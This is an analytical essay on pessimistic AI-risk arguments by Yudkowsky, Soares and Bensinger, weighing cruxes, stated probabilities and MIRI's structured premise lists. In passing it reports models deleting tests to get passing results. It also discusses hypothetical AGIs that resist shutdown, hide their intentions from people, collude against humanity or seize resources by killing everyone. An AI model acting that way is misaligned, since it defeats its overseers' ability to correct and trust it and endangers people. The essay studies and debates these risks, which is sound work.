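Pessimists often reply to a critic that he has refuted one claim but the conclusion survives, and sometimes they are plainly right. Item 19 on the lethality list is that nobody knows how to train an AI to care about particular things in the world, as opposed to the signals that reach it. In the discussion of the 2026 assessment, one commenter defended the item. Another objected that newer models delete a program's tests to get a passing result less often than older ones did, so developers can evidently push an AI's preferences towards the real goal. The defender replied that they leaned towards expecting superintelligences to care about the world itself, and claimed only that nobody knows what today's models want and that nobody can reliably choose it. The critic called these claims reasonable and recognised them as items 25 and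 17. The exchange seriously weakened item 19, but the worry behind it remained in those two items, which neither commenter disputed.

In the handbook version of *Double Crux*, Sabien warns about arguers who, consciously or not, bury their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that opponents waste time on the others. Yudkowsky's list of 43 points can have this effect. But he wrote the items as replies to other people's hopes, so it is no surprise that many of them aren't cruxes for his own pessimism.

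The reply is much weaker against criticism of the main structure. Jakub Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled these questions and perhaps can't, though he doesn't claim to have refuted the book on any of them.

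On the first question, the book compares alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Faults in a probe often show up only after launch, a nuclear reaction can speed up faster than its operators can respond, and computer defences have to withstand attackers who look for the most unusual weaknesses. Kraus replies that analogies can mislead, especially about a technology with no clear precedent. The book's online supplement accepts that some comparisons make alignment look easier, and lists ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which don't improve or copy themselves. Kraus counters that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence have so far been mostly fairly harmless chat assistants. He also doubts the book's comparison with natural selection, because natural selection had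 no engineers who could stop it, test the results and make changes.

Yudkowsky and Soares could give up every one of these analogies and still think alignment is extremely hard for some other reason. At this level their reply is sound, because the supporting arguments are alternatives to one another.

The bad answers to the three questions correspond closely to three claims that must all be true for the case for ruin to hold, so ruin can't be likelier than any one of those answers. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To justify that figure for everyone, Yudkowsky would have to be at least 99.5% sure of the bad answer to each question. If a critic persuaded him that one of those answers was only 80% likely, he could no longer be nearly certain of ruin, even if he didn't change his mind about the other two.

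The authors' answers also depend on one another. Kraus suggests that billions of other capable AIs might stop one that tried to seize power. The authors reply that people wouldn't know how to steer those AIs either, so the AIs could collude and leave humanity out. This reply assumes that alignment is very hard. If alignment is easier than the authors think, they lose their answer to the first question and much of their answer to the second.

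Kraus also proposes that developers use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The authors say that an AI which people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, much as a spacecraft that passes its tests on Earth may still fail near Mars. Kraus doesn't see why they expect such a clean break, and he guesses that they imagine a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence. Christiano, Karnofsky and the DeepMind team had questioned the same sharp break.

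Kraus thinks that visible harms along the way, such as job losses, deepfake scams or an attack with a biological weapon, could also frighten governments into acting. The authors reply in the supplement that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". This is close to the belief that Soares named as his crux three years earlier. Kraus says that assessing it would take a book of its own.

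## Probabilities and the worry about false precision

People who ask MIRI's writers for their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their minds if proved false, often ask for probabilities too, so a pessimist who turns down one request can seem to have turned down both. But declining to say how likely ruin is, declining to put numbers on the separate premises, and declining to name cruxes are three different refusals. A doctor who thinks her patient has an infection may be unable to say whether she is 85% or 95% sure, or how much each symptom contributed, and still know that a clean blood test would make her reconsider. So a good reason for withholding numbers isn't necessarily a good reason for withholding cruxes.

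### What each writer has declined to do

Of the three, only Yudkowsky seems to object on principle to giving a probability of ruin, and he sometimes gives one anyway. He once told Kevin Roose 99.5%, a figure that appears at the start of *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times article. In *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander remarks that Yudkowsky offers few numbers on when AGI will arrive, though he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

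Soares put the chance of ruin above 90% in 2022, and he also went through Carlsmith's premises one by one, which gave him 77% or 69% depending on the number of premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he calls the estimates "quick-and-dirty" and says that most of humanity's chance of survival comes from having more time than he expects. This fits his 77% estimate, where the 15% chance he gives to nobody being able to build dangerous systems by 2070 accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 23% left for survival. His complaint about Carlsmith was that people choose moderate figures out of modesty and then believe the product, but he didn't conclude that nobody should choose figures.

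Bensinger has asked other people for their probabilities. In 2021 he surveyed about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely this was to happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprints both questions and a more elaborate chart of people's views that he made in 2023. When Bensinger criticised Carlsmith's 5% in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, part of his worry was that people in the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good, kept "low-balling" the probability of AI risk in public. That complaint would make little sense if he thought such figures were useless.

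All three have also commented on cruxes. Soares has named humanity's competence as one, and he told Carlsmith that another might be whether general abilities differ sharply from narrow ones. Bensinger guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy was a "methodological crux" between him and Carlsmith. Yudkowsky has said the least about cruxes, and his published objections are to numbers. None of the three seems to have said that asking for cruxes invites false precision.

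### Yudkowsky's case against made-up numbers

Yudkowsky set out the objection in July 2008 in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He believes that the laws of probability govern all good reasoning under uncertainty, but that people often can't do the calculation. Someone trying to catch a ball shouldn't work out the probability of it landing in each spot, because their brain has a better method, which doesn't use words but is still subject to those laws. He advises against producing numbers by any procedure that isn't numerical, because this "only fools you into believing that you are more Bayesian than you actually are". A Bayesian here is someone who revises their beliefs as probability theory requires.

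Yudkowsky's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. A conference speaker had argued that the safety papers had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error, and that if they did, the machine had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world. Together these give a chance of at least one in a million, which is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. Yudkowsky accepted the argument that the physicists might be wrong, but he objected to the figures for three reasons. They made shaky reasoning seem authoritative. They kept people from asking what would follow from a general rule against experiments that nobody can prove safe. And they suggested that another physics paper might lower the risk, when he thought the speaker would have given the same figures whatever had been published.

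He also admits that his own attitudes are inconsistent. A lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did, yet he doesn't think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider won't destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He says he doesn't know what to do about this. He compares changing one of the figures to make them agree to scribbling on one of two conflicting maps until they match, when both might still be wrong.

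In December 2021 he applied the same reasoning to AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a dialogue in which he argues with several forecasters, some of them invented. Its main target is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power an AI would need by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Yudkowsky compares this to forecasting with a joke law of his own, that the lowest IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If somebody calculates that it now takes an IQ of 200 and that the cleverest people have 190, humanity has 15 years left. Even if the law were true, that answer would be worthless because somebody made up the 200.

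When another character presses him for his own forecast, Yudkowsky says he has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities for fear that "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He hasn't tried to name a median year, but he grants that his behaviour implies a probability distribution whose median falls well before 2050, and that he would be acting incoherently if it implied no distribution.

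The usual remedy for false precision is to use fewer digits or give a range, but this wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky. Cotra gave very wide ranges and several alternative calculations, and he thinks these probably made things worse, because frankness about uncertainty makes readers trust a report more. He wanted her to discard the estimate. So his worry is mainly that an unfounded number will displace better thinking, even if it is stated roughly.

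In a later thread on X he turned to "p(doom)", the slang for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. The thread, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes in full, has five objections:

- People should ask how likely doom is given some course of action.
- Two people with the same number may have wildly different models.
- The numbers are rough, and a mind may harm itself by forcing its intuitions into that form, so he doesn't force his own.
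- Most people lack the basic training in calibration (learning to make the things one calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) that would make their number meaningful.
- People use the number like an astrological sign, as a badge of who they are.

He suggests instead asking people for the smallest policy they think would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. This is close to asking for a crux, since anyone who answers has said what would have to change for them to stop expecting the worst. But the question still depends on probabilities. One commenter asked whether a policy "prevents" extinction if it lowers the risk to 50%, 10%, or 1%, and nobody can choose a minimum policy without deciding that. Others doubted that any single policy was both necessary and sufficient.

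### Is the silent judgment better?

Together, these passages form an argument against stating probabilities. People judge a question like AI risk with a mental model that they can't fully put into words. A stated probability conveys the conclusion they reach but loses most of the detail behind it. Anyone who reasons from that number has therefore replaced a better judgment with a worse one.

Catching a ball is a persuasive example partly because a player has caught thousands of them and knew within seconds whether each attempt had worked. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting the end of the world. Yudkowsky says in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that he learned which kinds of error to worry about from cases where he and earlier forecasters turned out to be wrong. That may be a real skill, but it comes from far fewer cases, and the feedback often took decades. He also accepts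 that people's intuitive probabilities about the timing of AGI won't be very good, so his claim has to be that unspoken judgment is less bad than stated probabilities.

One of his own examples is awkward for him, because his explicit claim was a better guide than his feelings. In his debate with Hanson, he had argued for lower bounds on how well AI systems would generalise, so systems that did better were compatible with his claims. But from how he felt when AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared, he thinks he must have half forgotten that the claims were only lower bounds.

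It is also unclear how much of the case for ruin cannot be put into words. Yudkowsky wrote 43 items, most of them arguments that other people can follow and dispute. He may well be unable to explain how he weighs them against one another, and a probability would summarise that weighing.

A single probability certainly loses detail. A commenter on the p(doom) thread compared it to an average. If two people at a party each have a list of numbers and learn that both lists average seven, they will probably think they agree, though the lists may have no numbers in common. Before the exchange, they at least knew that they knew nothing about each other's lists.

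Yudkowsky complains that a single probability of doom can hide very different models. The best remedy is to give more probabilities. Suppose Anna is certain that AGI would kill everyone if it came soon, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. Ben is certain that it will come soon, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it would kill everyone. Both put the chance of ruin soon at 50%, but if they gave a probability for each premise, they would see at once that Anna's hope lies in delay and Ben's in technical work. Yudkowsky's complaint therefore gives critics a reason to ask for the parts. So does his objection that people should ask about doom given some action, because answering that takes several conditional probabilities instead of one overall figure. One commenter on the thread said that the numbers worth discussing are mostly of this kind, such as the chance of a bad outcome given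 certain facts about misalignment and a certain strategy for reducing the risk. The post itself suggested separating the risk from building superintelligence soon with present methods from the risk all things considered.

The step about reasoning onward from the number is the strongest, and it applies mainly to probabilities for premises. People seldom do much with an overall probability except compare it with someone else's, but they ask for premise probabilities in order to multiply them. If each one is a clumsy translation of a feeling, the product combines all the errors. Soares's worry about Carlsmith is one version of this.

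However, stating a number doesn't oblige anyone to calculate with it, or to believe the result if they do. Soares multiplied his own figures, thought the answer too low, and kept his higher estimate. But the exercise showed him that his two totals for the same catastrophe disagreed, which he could not have learned from calling each step very likely. Yudkowsky conceded in the 2008 essay that putting feelings into numbers can expose inconsistencies of this kind, and added that it may not show how to repair them. Still, finding an inconsistency gives someone a reason to re-examine the evidence, which they would not have if they refused to compare their estimates.

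Probability theory also doesn't require people to state numbers. Karnofsky explains in *The Bayesian Mindset*, on his blog Cold Takes, that the theorems show only that people must act as if they had probabilities or else make inconsistent or self-defeating decisions. Yudkowsky agrees, so he can be a good Bayesian without stating his probability of ruin. But he can't use his silence to claim he has none, because by his own account his behaviour already reveals the probability his critics ask for.

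### Whether "probably" is safer than 70%

In 2008 Yudkowsky said he generally wrote words like "maybe", "probably" and "surely" because writing "40%", "70%" and "95%" instead would be silly. The obvious objection is that these words also express probabilities, but vaguely. If "probably" didn't mean something between 50% and 100%, the reader would learn nothing from it.

Vague words also let two people believe different things without noticing. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a draft paper by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues, opens with an example from 1961. President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and they told him it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement, but Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, said they had expected people to understand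 it as "not too good". The invasion failed, and a note in the published version quotes a historian's report that in 1977 Gray was still severely troubled that he hadn't insisted on figures.

Open Philanthropy asked the reviewers of Carlsmith's report for figures on similar grounds. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it acknowledges that the claims are imprecise and the probabilities subjective, and says it wants only a loose sense of where each reviewer stands. It adds that even rough probabilities are preferable to words like "plausible", "unlikely" or "significant risk". Most of Yudkowsky's 2008 objections to numbers don't apply to this modest use of them, because nobody has to believe that events they call 10% likely will happen exactly one time in ten.

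One reviewer still found it hard to give a probability because the claim itself was unclear. Carlsmith's conclusion was that practically all of humanity would permanently lose power, and the reviewer couldn't picture what that would be like or how the misaligned AIs would exercise their power. For example, it wasn't obvious whether the claim would cover a world run by computer emulations of human brains through voluntary trade. Carlsmith conceded that this was an edge case. Asking for a probability exposed the ambiguity, which might have remained if the reviewer had been allowed to write "plausible".

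There is good evidence that finely graded probabilities are worth having, at least in some fields. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a large tournament on world politics and rounded them to match common verbal expressions, including those that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate. If the finer distinctions had been false precision, removing them should not have reduced accuracy.

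To see why blurring costs accuracy, consider a common way of scoring forecasts. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event really has probability p and the forecaster says q, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the forecaster can't avoid it. The second comes from stating a probability other than the true one. For an event with a 95% probability, a forecaster who says 95% has an average penalty of 0.0475. If the forecaster instead says "very likely" and a reader takes that to mean 80%, the average penalty is 0.07, almost 50% higher. Rounding 87% to 90% adds less than 0.001, so dropping the last digit makes little difference.

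Friedman and colleagues conclude that explicit probabilities are justifiable even on subjects as complex as world politics. This counts heavily against Yudkowsky's preference for using "maybe" and "probably" to tell other people what one thinks. It counts less against his point about the ball, because the researchers compared numbers with less precise versions of the same numbers. They didn't compare forecasters who wrote down probabilities with forecasters who acted on a feeling they never expressed. Forecasters can also learn from their scores on tournament questions, but nobody can practice predicting AI doom this way. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a numerical basis was likely to be better than a vague feeling, and a person with a good forecasting record has some numerical basis for their numbers.

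Cotra's report allows a rough comparison between a published forecast and one that was only implied. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that many of her assumptions had held up, usually against the people who challenged them, but that a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. The dates people now defend range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates defended mostly by those who think the current approach to AI will fail. Yudkowsky's implied median, somewhere well before 2050, looks better than Cotra's so far. But nobody can say how much better, because he never named a year and "well before 2050" could mean 2025 or 2040.

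People who reason in steps using words can fail to notice the total probability falling. Somebody might say that one thing will probably happen, that a second will probably follow, and that both together are therefore probable. If "probably" means 70% each time, the chance of both is 49%. People who use numbers can make the opposite mistake, putting moderate figures on many stages and believing a product that is too low. Pessimists tend to warn about that mistake, but their own case has several steps that must all be true, so they are at least as exposed to the other.

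### Near-certainty about the whole

People who decline to say how likely each part of their argument is can sometimes still reasonably be more than 90% sure of its conclusion. Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that forecasting new things is nearly impossible, except for conclusions one can reach while ignorant of almost all the details. Before 2020, a person could be confident that there would eventually be a global pandemic, though nobody could have predicted that one would start in November 2019. In the same way, he thinks he can know that people will eventually build AGI without knowing who will do it or how. If ruin is like the pandemic, a pessimist can be sure of it and still have nothing useful to say about which AI will cause it, or in what year.

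Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people who are unsure of their own judgment should adopt a more modest number. A character in the essay tells him to widen his forecast towards the one that most sensible people accept. Yudkowsky replies with the example of somebody whose median date for AGI is 50,000 years away. That forecast looks humble because it is spread so widely, but it implies about 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years. A distribution that looks modest about one question can be extremely confident about another. By the same reasoning, 50% isn't a neutral probability of ruin, and pessimists aren't obliged to adopt it.

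This defends ignorance about the routes to ruin, but not about the three claims the pessimists' case depends on, which are about the difficulty of alignment, the power of a misaligned AGI and the human response. Someone who puts ruin above 90% has already set a minimum for all three, whether or not they want to discuss them, because the three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before, must multiply to more than 90%. If they are equal, each must be above about 96.5%, because 0.965³ ≈ 0.90. For Yudkowsky's 99.5%, each must be about 99.8%.

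Figures such as 99.5% are far more exact than anything critics ask for. A pessimist who declines to estimate the separate parts because people can't judge such things so finely cannot consistently claim 99.5% either. Going from 99% to 99.5% halves the chance of survival, so it requires evidence that roughly doubles the odds of doom. To be consistent, Yudkowsky could say only that ruin is very probable, roughly as he wrote in 2008. That would still be alarming enough to justify almost any policy he wants, but critics could fairly ask why the probability should be 95% and not 70%, and "very probable" does not distinguish the two.

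Soares is less open to this criticism because he gives probabilities for separate premises. He gave two of Carlsmith's three premises 95% each, which is about what his overall confidence requires, and a critic can dispute either of them. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms takes a similar line to his MIRI colleagues. He detests the p(doom) meme and would rather discuss ideas than check whether someone has the right probability, but he is happy to use probability as a tool in the discussion.

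A pessimist can name a crux without giving a probability by saying, for example, "If ordinary training kept producing highly capable agents that didn't resist shutdown, I would no longer expect ruin." This statement contains no figure, so it can't be falsely precise or rest on a made-up probability. A rough figure helps only when the pessimist would become less sure without changing sides, and then "I would go from nearly certain to about even" is precise enough.

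## Structured versions of the argument written at MIRI

Since 2013, MIRI's writers have several times written out the premises of an argument without giving any of them a probability, for different readers and with different aims. The premises they chose, and their answers to people who disputed those premises, are better evidence of what they reject than their general remarks about splitting arguments up.

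### Five theses, 2013

An early version, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), has a form close to that of a mathematical proof. MIRI starts from five theses about factual questions:

- Intelligence explosion: a sufficiently smart AI can quickly make itself smarter, for example by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing time on servers, and it will reach a very high level before such methods run out.
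- Orthogonality: intelligence can serve almost any goal.
- Convergent instrumental goals: an AI needs matter and energy whether it wants to fill a galaxy with happy beings or with paperclips.
- Complexity of value: even an idealised account of what humans want is long, so an AI with a randomly chosen goal is very unlikely to want it too.
- Fragility of value: an AI with 90% of human values would not deliver 90% of what people care about. MIRI imagines an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much less prone to boredom. It might spend most of its computing power replaying a single perfect experience.

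MIRI thought these theses implied two lemmas, or intermediate conclusions. The first is that programmers can't make a powerful AI safe by giving it a list of goals that sound good. For example, an AI asked to make people happy would turn everyone's pleasure centres up to maximum. Programmers would need an AI that works out what people would want on reflection, perhaps by studying how people make decisions. The second is that people can build a safe AI, but only with a lot of extra work and cleverness. MIRI concluded that basic research should start as early as possible, and that a careful project would need some advantage over careless ones.

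The five theses were meant to explain MIRI's strategy, especially why it did research instead of concentrating on keeping AI away from bad people. Their conclusion is much milder than the one Yudkowsky reached in 2022. MIRI called the extra difficulty of building a safe AI large but "bounded", and somebody who accepted all five theses could still expect researchers to overcome it in time. The argument for near-certain ruin also needs the claim that they won't, which none of the theses covers.

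MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) lists the "four most important premises underlying our mission," and critics now also use the word "premises." The first is that humans have a very general ability to solve problems, which MIRI calls intelligence.

### The challenge to Bryan Caplan, 2016

The economist Bryan Caplan had named unfriendly AI among several disasters that he thought unlikely. He asked people who feared only some disasters why those were so much more compelling than the rest. Yudkowsky (2016), in *So Far*, replied by asking which of four statements Caplan denied:

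1. Orthogonality, from which it follows that AIs are not automatically nice.
2. Instrumental convergence, so an AI can hurt people without hating them: they are made of atoms it can use, and it will want to hide its intentions from them.
3. In scenarios that seem more plausible than not, AIs might gain ability very quickly, or become far more able than people, or both.
4. Together these make unfriendly AI a critical problem that somebody has to solve.

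He then gave four reasons, A to D, why the problem might be hard. (A) Superhuman intelligence puts far greater stress on a design than weaker systems do, just as a rocket must withstand far greater stress than a bridge. (B) The design may have to work the first time, like a probe to Neptune that nobody can go out and repair. (C) A misaligned AI may search intelligently for holes in its makers' precautions, so the makers need the habits of cryptographers. (D) The people building AI have no immediate incentive to solve these problems and have shown little interest in them.

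Someone who accepts claims 1 to 4 but rejects A to C could conclude that there is a serious problem which engineers will solve with moderate effort.

Yudkowsky also said that if AGI turns out not to destroy everything, at least one of several things must have happened. People may have sharply changed how they talk and act about the issue. He may have been wrong to reject moral internalism, roughly the idea that a mind which understands morality will be moved by it. The problem may have been far easier than it looked, or methods for making weaker systems safe may have worked surprisingly well on superhuman ones. He added "something else surprising" to cover any other explanation. Except for that last entry, these are close to the cruxes that critics later asked him for.

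He wrote that such an outcome "wouldn't be extremely surprising", though he would have needed to learn some new fact. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.5% he later gave Kevin Roose, so his confidence seems to have risen a great deal. But statements 1 to 4 and reasons A to D are compatible with either level of confidence, so a reader who has only a list of premises can't tell whether its writer thinks ruin is likely or practically certain.

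Caplan (2016), in a reply also titled *So Far*, went through the four statements in order. He agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice, though he found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge, and he accepted the second. He rejected the third because he thought Hanson had won the debate with Yudkowsky about sudden gains in ability. He added that every scenario literally has a "possibility" of such gains, so he wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame. He also rejected the fourth, saying that no creature is automatically nice. He said that for the conclusion to follow, the first statement would have to be that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he feared these AIs no more than he feared un-nice governments.

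In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that "possibility" means nothing and only probabilities matter. He then offered Caplan three possible explanations for his lack of worry. Caplan might think that an AI bent on making paperclips would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, that it would be harmless at human level and wouldn't become much smarter, or that nobody would build anything so un-nice except a government that meant to. Yudkowsky readily divided his disagreement with Caplan into parts, even though Caplan had disputed two of his four statements.

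Another commenter noticed a tension in Caplan's answers. Caplan had agreed with the second statement, which seems to imply that people could easily make a dangerous AI by accident, yet he feared only those made deliberately. He could reply that single-minded AIs are improbable unless somebody wants one, which is Yudkowsky's third option.

One reader treated the statements just as Soares later feared people would. They gave each of the four a probability of 50%, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. But the fourth statement is an inference from the other three. Anyone who accepts the inference should give it 100%, which doubles the product to 12.5%. The reader doubted the inference on the grounds that most AI programs fail to work and designers don't pick programs at random. Even 6% is more than twice the risk of extinction that Bentham's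 Bulldog called insane to accept.

### Ten basic reasons, April 2023

Seven years later, Bensinger published *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He uses the term "STEM-level AGI" for AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans. Bensinger's ten reasons are, in brief:

1. STEM-level AGI would far outdo human scientists immediately or very soon.
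2. The danger lies in any plan powerful enough to achieve something very hard, and not in some murky property such as self-awareness.
3. Present methods will produce AIs whose plans are more like random samples from all the plans that would work than like the plans of very clever humans.
4. What makes human plans safer is a lot of complicated machinery in the human brain, which an AI won't acquire by being raised like a child.
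5. STEM-level AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away, and probably isn't 50 or 150.
6. Nobody knows how to align it, or has a much better idea than ten years ago.
7. Complex software on which safety depends usually goes wrong in unexpected ways.
8. Neither AI researchers nor the wider world take the problem seriously.
9. Developers can't see inside present AIs, and mostly train them on behaviour that only stands in for what they want.
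10. Many abilities that a civilisation would need to use such an AI safely are far out of reach.

To illustrate the second and third reasons, he imagines a plan picked at random from all those that would produce fast-running computer emulations of human brains. He thinks that anyone who carried it out would very probably kill everyone, because most such plans involve gathering resources and removing threats. The example does not depend on an AI having desires.

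Bensinger thinks each difficulty could be addressed separately, but that together they put humanity in a very dark situation. So he describes survival as a conjunction, much as Soares did. He also says the core concern fits in a tweet: an AI doing science will gain a decisive advantage over humans, nobody is on track to know how to aim it, and AIs with unintended goals tend to try to control all resources. Unlike the ten reasons, these three claims are plainly premises of one argument. Most of the ten reasons support one of the three claims, while others, such as the fifth and eighth, concern how much time and effort people will have for the problem.

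He says he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, so his fifth reason is a crux for him, at least at the extreme. He doesn't think it very important to agree on a date, though, because he thinks AGI would still be the largest single risk if it were 50 years away.

### The reply to David Chalmers, May 2023

Chalmers's request for a canonical argument led to the most careful of these versions. Bensinger first recommended Yudkowsky's reply to Caplan as a "pseudo-deductive argument" that would let people say which premises they wanted to examine. He also mentioned Carlsmith's report as an option, although he had criticised its 5% two years before. He then offered his own argument in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*:

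1. Averting instrumental pressures is hard. As a strong default, without breakthroughs in alignment, a STEM-level AGI will want to kill everyone if it can, provided that it understands its situation and places no value on human survival for its own sake.
2. Loading values is hard. As a strong default, without such breakthroughs, STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival as an end.
3. Early systems will be very capable. As a strong default, without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs to a level where they understand their situation and can kill all humans if they want.
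4. Conditional ruin. If there will very likely be no breakthroughs of either kind before people invent STEM-level AGI, then, given premises 1 to 3, it is very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.
5. Inadequacy. There will very likely be no such breakthroughs before then.

Therefore it is very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill all humans.

Bensinger usually uses "early" to mean within five years of the invention. He dates the invention from when a developer correctly judges that it could build such a system within a year.

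He divides the first three premises into ten subclaims. Under premise 1, for example, he argues that STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals by default, and that killing everyone would serve most goals if there were an easy and reliable way to do it. He says these two subclaims are enough to show that careless developers would be catastrophically dangerous. He also makes a much stronger claim, that the most careful developers will fail as well. They would want their AGI to perform a "pivotal act", such as preventing other AGIs from destroying the world, and he argues that an AI strong enough to do that is hard to make safe.

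Written this way, the argument is valid, so a critic who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Bensinger notes that a critic could object to premise 4. Each of the first three premises begins with "As a strong default", and a critic could grant all three defaults but deny that they are jointly strong enough to make ruin very likely. He says he could respond by switching to a probabilistic argument, or by stipulating that "strong default" means "strong enough to make premise 4 true".

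The stipulation saves premise 4 by moving the whole dispute into premises 1 to 3, whose strength now depends on what the conclusion needs. Suppose that "very likely" means 90%, and that ruin comes about through four things: no breakthroughs, an AGI that doesn't value human survival, one that can kill everyone, and one that wants to. If each has a 90% probability given the others before it, the chance of all four is

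0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

For the conclusion to reach 90% this way, each premise would need a probability of about 97.4%. A critic who reads "strong default" as 90% can therefore accept every premise in its ordinary sense and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Bensinger's other option, the probabilistic argument, would have to supply the missing numbers, and he doesn't attempt it. Beyond these two answers, he says only that the premise is "fairly obvious at a glance".

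Premise 5 has a similar gap. The premise is that breakthroughs are very unlikely, but in defending it Bensinger "weakly" predicts that there won't be any. He explains that the premise is stronger than the conclusion requires, since a breakthrough might not be enough to prevent disaster. That is a fair point, but it makes the argument depend on how likely ruin is after a breakthrough, which the five premises don't cover. If there is a 60% chance of no breakthroughs, and ruin is 95% likely in that case, this contributes 57 percentage points to the total probability of ruin. For the total to reach 90%, ruin would have to be about 83% likely even after a breakthrough.

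Chalmers had also asked for MIRI's canonical case for individual premises, especially the first, second and fifth. Bensinger collected links but doubted that a canonical source existed. He knew of no good source for MIRI's full view of why STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals. He also didn't think MIRI had written a centralised argument for premise 5, because its staff were much more interested in changing the situation that premise describes than in writing about it. On why alignment looks hard, he quoted Soares, whose main reason is his experience of working on the problem, a reason that readers without that experience can't check.

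Bensinger admits to "some arbitrariness" in where he puts his supporting arguments, and his use of the lethality list shows why. He cites each of the first 33 items somewhere in the post or its notes, 26 of them under the subclaim that developers won't be able to give an early AGI goals good enough for safety. One of those 26 is item 23, on why an AI would resist shutdown, which he also quotes in support of premise 1. It belongs in both places because an AI that resists correction is dangerous in itself and is harder to give the right goals. Refuting item 23 would therefore weaken two premises at once, and anyone who gave them separate probabilities would need to allow for that.

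He cites none of the last ten items by number. They include the schemes for having AIs watch one another and the complaints about the field of AI safety. The complaints would seem to fit under premise 5, which is about whether researchers will make breakthroughs in time. Yudkowsky's 2025 edition of the list also cut most of them, so two MIRI writers have now stated the case largely without them.

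### What readers disputed

Several commenters on Bensinger's post attacked particular premises, as he had hoped. One thought premise 1 was overstated, because an unaligned AGI would by default be indifferent to human survival, and would want to kill people only if it was confident that it could replace all the human work that keeps it running. An AGI that can do science might be a long way from designing a world economy without people. Bensinger partly allows for this, since he claims only that the AGI will want to kill people if it sees a sufficiently cheap and reliable way. But the objection then applies to premise 3, where he has to show that early AGIs will have such a way.

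Premise 3 drew the most direct attack. A reader argued that Bensinger and his sources assume that thinking alone can give an AGI a decisive lead in technology. The reader said that extra thinking brings diminishing returns, because new technology also requires experiments and solutions to unforeseen practical problems. If so, AI would progress more slowly and people would have more time. Another reader replied that human technology had appeared almost from nothing once humans existed, and that nanotechnology is only a lower bound on what an AGI might achieve. Barnett's objection to the lethality list and Caplan's to the 2016 statements raised the same question of how quickly greater intelligence would give an AI more power.

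A third critic objected to the step from having preferences to having a dangerous goal. An AGI might act competently on some preferences without having a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes, so nobody could predict that it would push hard in any one direction. The critic accepted that such an AGI could still be frightening, but thought the case for its being reliably lethal depended largely on the assumption of a single goal.

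Bensinger's replies mostly defend the premises. When somebody objected that an AI could seek novelty without steering towards any particular state of the world, he answered that an AI counts as goal-directed in his sense if it arranges the world to have more new experiences, but not if it merely picks the action least like its previous ones. The same commenter suggested that an AGI would know that its goals only approximate what its creators wanted, and might therefore hold back. Bensinger replied that evolution created humans, who don't adopt its aim of leaving as many descendants as possible. The commenter pointed out that evolution isn't an agent and wanted nothing, which leaves open how an AI would regard creators who did want something.

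He was less definite about where the threshold for STEM-level AGI lies. When readers asked which humans he was comparing it with, he suggested perhaps the top 5% of Americans with doctorates in the sciences. He also proposed counting any system that would eventually build a superintelligence, given enough time, data and equipment. He said he didn't know what the "basic mental machinery" in his definition was. He thought GPT-4 lacked some of what top scientists have, but called this "a gestalt impression" from comparing their outputs. Here he does rely on an overall judgment that he can't break down. Every premise is about STEM-level AGI, so without a clearer way to recognise it, critics can't easily tell when the premises begin to apply.

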